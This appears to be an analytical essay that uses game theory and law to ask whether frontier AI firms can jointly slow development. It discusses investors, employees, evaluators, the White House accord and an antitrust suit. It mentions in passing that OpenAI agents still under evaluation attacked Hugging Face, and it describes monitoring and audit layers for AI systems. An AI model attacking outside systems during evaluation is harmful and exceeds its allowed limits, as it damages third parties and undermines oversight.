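OpenAI used to cap its investors' profits, an arrangement that Weiss (2026) discusses alongside Anthropic's trust in *Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups*. In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation without the cap. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors, but it also received about a quarter of the shares. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation therefore gets richer when the company does, which gives it some of a shareholder's reasons to race.

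The new arrangement may not last either. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked state attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement because its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. The same article cites a law paper that rates Anthropic's structure as better, though a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end its trust.

### What investors' reactions can show

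In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that OpenAI would publish its own prospectus before Anthropic priced its shares. Berkowitz reports that when Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale in September, he said the company would do its safety work better while private. That suggests he expected public shareholders to make restraint harder. But OpenAI's existing investors also want a return, and Anthropic's founders kept control when they sold shares. The postponement is better evidence of Altman's view of public markets than of whether OpenAI would hold back if its rivals did.

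Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced that it would delay its next AI model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, puts the rise at roughly 7 per cent when the market opened. Parekh (2026) cites Reuters' figure of about 8 per cent, to $98.85, in early trading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) gives a higher figure for the close, but its time stamp is several hours before the market closed.

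The share price is weak evidence that investors wanted Anthropic to slow down, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were already moving a great deal. According to Parekh, they had fallen below their original price of $83 the week before. They must have recovered to about $91.50 before the announcement, a gain of more than 10 per cent within days. Nolan reports rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company had not confirmed. Amodei's essay also proposed new laws, which investors may have thought would hurt rivals more than Anthropic.

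Even if the delay did cause the rise, it isn't clear why. In the table, a shareholder gets 37.5 from a joint race and 7.5 if the firm holds back alone. If the delay had amounted to full restraint, an 8 per cent rise would make sense only if investors thought Anthropic's rival was about 78 per cent likely to follow, and no rival had promised to. Investors may have thought that a six-week delay would cost little, or that a company with more secure models would be worth more. If they believed that holding back alone was better than a joint race, S would exceed P, and the firm would be in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game.

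Anthropic's spending commitments are stronger evidence about investors' incentives because they bind the company for longer than a day. Fortune reported that the commitments totalled about $895 billion in an updated filing of 2 November, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic is relying on rapid growth to pay for them.

Obligations of this kind can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose coming second is worth 50 instead of nothing, and everything else is as in the shareholder's row. Racing alone (T) is then worth 71.3 and joint restraint (R) is worth 75, so the shareholder prefers joint restraint. If the firm also owes 40 whether it comes first or second, T falls to 41.3 but R falls to 35, and racing alone becomes the better outcome. R falls further because the firm always pays the 40 under joint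 restraint, but if it races alone and causes a disaster, the firm is destroyed and the debt is never paid.

The effect of the $895 billion in commitments on Anthropic depends on how much of it the company could cancel or resell. Anthropic could also slow its capability research and use the computers for safety research or to serve customers instead. The commitments make a long slowdown harder to afford, but they don't by themselves show that Anthropic prefers to race.

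### What employees want

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July open letter by employees of frontier firms, is the best public evidence of what the staff want. According to Willison, the number of signatures grew from 1,171 to 1,324 by early August. The signatories include senior leaders, such as Meta AI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

In a personal comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people much-needed time but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His comment, like the letter itself, fits both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, because nobody asked the signatories what they would want if every rival stopped.

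The letter also doesn't show what most employees think. Anthropic alone has more than 2,500, and those who didn't sign may disagree or may not have wanted to take a public position. Fortune (2026) found the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter, so their employees probably needed little courage to sign it.

Disagreement about speed can reach the top of a firm. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a debate inside OpenAI over how fast it could safely go. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had written that no firm had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI's staff used their power in 2023 to bring back a chief executive, and they could use it to demand a slowdown if enough of them came to share Pachocki's view.

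Money may hold employees back. Fore (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees were expected to gain unprecedented wealth from the sale of shares, and that Amodei was said to worry that AI workers were putting money before mission. In the table, an employee with the same fear of disaster but shares worth three times as much would be in a prisoner's dilemma. An employee who had already sold their shares would have less reason to want the firm to win.

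### Three dismissals

Employees who object also risk their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

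Outsiders can't tell from these statements whose account is right. A firm has good reasons to protect confidential information and could enforce confidentiality rules whether or not it wanted a slowdown, so the dismissals are weak evidence of which game OpenAI is in. Employees who see a colleague lose a job after dealing with an evaluator may still share less, even if the company acted fairly.

### Whether recruits can make rivals copy restraint

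Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on the labour market, because he expects rivals to copy the responsible practices that attract recruits to Anthropic. He encourages this by asking recruits to tell the firms they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says the effect still works to some extent for companies that are not in the lead.

If recruits preferred firms that held back, their choices could change the game. Suppose that when one firm races alone, talent worth 20 moves from that firm to its restrained rival. In the shareholder's row, T then falls from 67.5 to 47.5 and S rises from 7.5 to 27.5, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a critical belief of 0.8. If the talent were worth more than 30, each firm would do best to hold back whatever the other did.

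However, Amodei's evidence is his own account of Anthropic's recruiting, and it concerns responsible practices in general. A firm can copy some of these from a rival, such as safety testing, without slowing down. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the firms they turned down about how much the practice mattered.

The labour market can also work against Anthropic. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in recent months, some arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. If enough people with scarce skills left, racing would become more expensive for Anthropic. But if people who cared more about the shares replaced them,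 the firm would have a staff more willing to race.

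## Whether transparency and verified commitments can work without coercion

Founders who want to slow down still need some way to rely on their rivals. Something other than a state can sometimes provide it even if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and openness can be insufficient even if the race is an assurance game. People commonly infer the opposite in both cases, but frontier firms may well face conditions in which those inferences fail.

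### Restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Frontier firms train one model after another, so each can respond to what its rivals did last time. Suppose two firms compete for a new prize every year, racing carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and a lone racer wins nine times out of ten. Each year a firm gets 81 if it races alone (T), 50 if both hold back (R), 45 if both race (P) and 9 if only its rival races (S). Suppose also that both firms hold back until one of them races, and that both then race every year. The firm that breaks away gains 31 in the first year, by getting 81 instead of 50, and loses 5 in every later year, by getting 45 instead of 50.

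The choice depends on the weight a firm puts on the future, δ, which is the value to it of a payoff next year as a fraction of the same payoff now. The weight is lower if the firm is impatient or doubts that there will be a next year. Holding back pays if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

which is 31/36 here, or 0.86. A firm that discounts next year's payoffs by 10 per cent has a δ of 0.9, so it would hold back without any state making it do so. Greater danger lowers the bar. At a 30 per cent risk, T is 63 and P is 35, and a δ of 0.46 is enough.

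The threat behind this arrangement is credible, because racing is each firm's best reply to a rival that races. But it is also an equilibrium for every firm to race every year. So although repetition makes restraint possible in a prisoner's dilemma, each firm still has to believe that the others have settled on restraint too.

### When one round can settle the race

The calculation assumes that the firm that held back can still retaliate. Suppose a year of racing alone gives the racer some chance, k, of a lead so large that it gets 81 in every later year whatever its rival does. Restraint then requires

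δ(1 − k) ≥ 31/36.

If k is above about 14 per cent, no firm will hold back, however patient it is. If δ is 0.95, the limit falls to about 9 per cent. A lead could become that large if AI systems build their own successors faster than a rival can catch up.

Restraint also breaks down if the firms know which round will be the last. Nobody can retaliate after the final round, so both race in it. Because they will race then anyway, the threat of doing so can't deter either firm from racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If everyone could tell which training run would produce superintelligence, restraint in the earlier runs would give the firms no basis for trust.

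The risk of a catastrophe that ends the game can make restraint harder or easier to sustain, depending on the cause. If the catastrophe can happen even while the two firms hold back, perhaps because of a developer outside their agreement, they have less reason to hold back because future rounds are less likely to happen. A firm with a δ of 0.95 would normally hold back, but a 10 per cent yearly chance that an outsider ends everything lowers its δ to 0.855, just under the threshold of 0.86. If only the firms' own racing can cause the catastrophe, the loss of all future rounds is a further reason to hold back, though a firm couldn't learn from the mistake if it happened. When the 10 per cent risk from racing in the example threatens every later prize as well as the current one, the threshold falls to about 0.66.

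### Trust that has to last

In an assurance game, each firm has to become and stay sure enough of its rival's restraint. In the earlier example, the critical belief is 0.8, so a firm that is 85 per cent sure of its rival's restraint holds back. The rival then releases a surprisingly strong model, which is three times as likely if it has been racing in secret. The firm's confidence drops to 65 per cent and it starts to race, although the rival may have had a good idea without racing at all.

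Regular inspection can repair this kind of damage. Suppose an inspector catches secret racing 60 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean report after the surprise raises the firm's confidence from 65 back to 83 per cent, so it can go on holding back. The less trust there is at the start, the better the inspector has to be. To raise a firm's confidence from 70 to 80 per cent, the inspector needs to catch about 42 per cent of secret racing. To reach 80 per cent from 50, it needs to catch 75 per cent, and from 30, it needs to catch 89 per cent.

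The rival also has to know that the firm has seen the report. Otherwise, the rival may race because it fears the firm is about to. Published reports therefore do more good than private ones with the same findings.

### How long a firm can race in secret

Fudenberg and Koh work out how much secrecy there can be before a slowdown fails. In one version of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm releases its advances after a fixed delay, the observation lag L, and its rival sees only what it has released. Two firms start at the pace that safety research can match. If one then races in secret, the other keeps to the safe pace until the lag has passed, then races too. By that time the secret racer has a lead that it never loses. If the safe pace is half of full speed, a six-month lag gives the secret racer a lead equal to three months of racing at full speed.

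Fudenberg and Koh prove that the effect of the lag depends on the effective hazard. If the hazard is below their lower cutoff, the firms prefer a joint race and joint pacing cannot hold, no matter how short the lag is. If the hazard always exceeds the upper cutoff, joint pacing can hold with any lag. In between, it can hold if and only if the lag is no longer than a limit, L*, at which racing in secret and then facing a race is exactly as profitable as pacing forever.

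We can calculate L* for the earlier example, with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0, by treating one unit of time as a year and keeping the hazard constant. The firms in the third column value a dollar of profit a year from now at about 5 cents, and those in the fourth at about 22 cents. Both discount rates are steep because profits in the example grow very fast.

| Hazard | Chance of disaster in the first year of a race | Longest workable lag, impatient firms | Longest workable lag, more patient firms |
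|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 45% | 1.1 months | 2.6 months |
| 0.7 | 50% | 2.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 0.8 | 55% | 4.2 months | 9.8 months |
| 0.9 | 59% | 7.3 months | 17 months |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show how sensitive the result is to the lag. Firms that could keep to a slowdown with a two-month lag might abandon it with a six-month lag, even though they fear a disaster just as much.

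Transparency can therefore change the game as well as the players' beliefs. When the lag is longer than L*, a firm gains by racing while its rival holds back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Shortening the lag below L* removes that gain and leaves the firms in something like an assurance game. Both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so even firms that see each other perfectly can race if each expects the other to.

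The model assumes that an unreleased system earns nothing and endangers nobody, which fits AI badly. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under evaluation, so a firm racing in secret would face some danger before it earned any money. That makes secret racing less attractive, but a firm can also use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, which makes secret racing more attractive.

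### What embedded evaluators can see

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators. An evaluator with an employee's access could see when a training run starts, how much computing power it uses and how good the unreleased models are. Rivals would otherwise learn most of this only when the firm released a product.

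Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, as Amodei wrote in November, and OpenAI has promised to admit them.

The other American developers have promised something weaker. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, firms that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

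1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the firm fixes any problems.

On the third layer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their outside auditors.

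These auditors may make AI safer, but their job is to check whether a firm's safety controls work. A firm could pass the audit while training its next model as fast as it can. Unless the auditors also report on speed, they will do little to shorten the observation lag. The accord does not limit speed either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed it after dissenting from the call for pacing, so rivals can learn little from a signature about who wants to slow down.

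Much would stay hidden even with a capable evaluator inside every one of these firms. Firms may remove evidence from what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment to avoid helping other developers go faster. An evaluator could partly avoid this problem by publishing only a verdict, such as that the firm is keeping to its announced pace, without explaining the firm's methods. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluator's judgement, which is harder if the firm pays for the work or can end the arrangement. Chinese developers have not signed the accord, so an American firm worried about them would learn nothing from it.

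Evaluators also need to know what counts as racing. A firm that halts a large training run but moves its researchers to work on better algorithms has slowed down by one measure but perhaps not by another. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their records of pretraining loss, which could be part of a common measure. However, rivals want to know about the run in progress, which published records don't cover.

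### What penalties add

A state can remove the temptation to race by fining firms that do it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone is worth 31 more than joint restraint, so an expected penalty of more than 31 is enough. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the state catches the firm and collects. If that chance is one half, the fine has to exceed 62. If it is one quarter, the fine has to exceed 124, which is more than the whole prize and may be more than the firm can pay. Better inspection therefore lets the state deter racing with a smaller fine.

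The next table shows what a penalty on every firm that races would do to the prisoner's dilemma in this section and to the assurance game with T = 45, R = 50, P = 25 and S = 5:

| Expected penalty | Starting from the prisoner's dilemma | Starting from the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| None | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game, critical belief 0.80 |
| 10 | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game, critical belief 0.40 |
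| 22 | Prisoner's dilemma | Restraint is always best |
| 33 | Assurance game, critical belief 0.60 | Restraint is always best |
| 40 | Restraint is always best | Restraint is always best |

A small penalty can help firms that already want joint restraint. In the assurance game, a penalty of 10 halves the confidence each firm needs in the other, because it makes a joint race less attractive relative to being left behind. The same penalty achieves nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. Firms in an assurance game might therefore welcome a modest law, mainly for its effect on their rivals.

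A state can also compel disclosure and let firms set their own pace. Amodei proposes a law that would require firms to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and of frontier AI overall. The assessments, audits and evaluators would mostly give rivals and regulators more information, which might be enough for a slowdown if the observation lag is the only obstacle.

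Hashim and colleagues describe three proposals before Congress that go further than disclosure: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

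The power to block a release makes racing less profitable because a firm can't sell a blocked model, but the firm could still use it in its own research. A long approval process would also widen the gap between what a firm has built and what its rivals can see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a wider gap makes secret racing more tempting, so a regulator that delays releases would have good reason to report on unreleased systems as well.

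### A lawsuit against slowing down

American law may currently penalize rival AI firms for agreeing to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not cover a firm that decides on its own to slow down.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his call for pacing, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in northern California. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they want a jury trial, an order to stop the conduct, and damages of three times their losses. They claim that a slowdown harms them by making their subscriptions less valuable.

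The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that firms would need a narrow waiver from competition law for some conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The day after that, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the firms knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

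The plaintiffs do not allege that the firms' safety fears are fake, and they do not object to firms asking the government for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The case shows how competition law can interfere with the process by which firms come to trust each other. In an assurance game, a public call for restraint and a prompt public answer help because each side can see what the other wants. The plaintiffs present the same exchange as an offer and an acceptance that formed an agreement. The firms can point out that talking about safety is not the same as agreeing on how fast to develop models, and that several of them released new models in the following weeks.

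Even a modest risk of lawsuits under competition law could make joint restraint harder to sustain. Suppose firms that restrain themselves jointly face an expected cost of 2 from lawsuits, while a firm that restrains itself alone faces none. In the assurance game above, R falls from 50 to 48 and the critical belief rises from 0.80 to 0.87. If the expected cost is more than 5, R falls below T and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, so competition law could create the problem that people want the state to solve.

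Legal risk also makes the firms' conduct harder to interpret. Amodei did not describe Anthropic's training delay as a response to OpenAI's pauses, and it may not have been one. But a company facing this lawsuit would have had good reason to avoid that description even if it was true.

A private contract would not solve the problem. Firms could in principle agree that any firm that speeds up must pay the others, which would work like a fine. But they would need a court to enforce the payment, and courts do not normally enforce agreements that break competition law.

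### Whether firms need an exemption

Some lawmakers had begun to address this problem before September. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in the year senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. The plaintiffs in *Buist* point out that Congress had enacted no exemption when they sued. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill meant to keep competition law from deterring legitimate joint work on AI security.

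The firms later went further and approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out, so the administration was in effect accusing the firms of wanting a cartel. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce federal competition law, also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves.

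However, the two requests are compatible. A firm would make both if it wanted joint restraint and doubted that Congress would act soon, but it would also make both if it wanted a cartel.

Lawyers disagree about whether firms need an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that firms have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because several existing procedures offer some protection and oversight. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of competition experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Hardly any wanted Congress to write a special exemption. The most common view was that existing law can handle such agreements but that guidance would help, such as a Justice Department letter reviewing a proposed agreement in advance.

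Those who think existing law is enough rely on the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. This rule should protect firms that share methods for testing models or adopt a common standard for evaluators, since customers benefit and the firms still compete.

An agreement on speed is harder to defend. One of the Chamber's experts cited the *National Society of Professional Engineers* case. The engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. If the precedent applies, firms can't justify suppressing competition by pointing to another kind of benefit, even survival. The expert wanted guidance for AI firms but thought judges and competition agencies were the wrong people to weigh safety against competition.

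The White House accord leaves open whether commitments can work without coercion. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. But Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Yet the administration has dismissed the exemption the firms say they need to agree on a pace.

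A compulsory speed limit would avoid much of this difficulty, because a firm that obeys a law doesn't need an agreement with its rivals. The plaintiffs in *Buist* stress that no agency compelled the conduct they object to. Firms that want to slow down together may therefore be legally safer asking the government for a binding limit than agreeing on a voluntary one, even if they trust each other to keep a promise.
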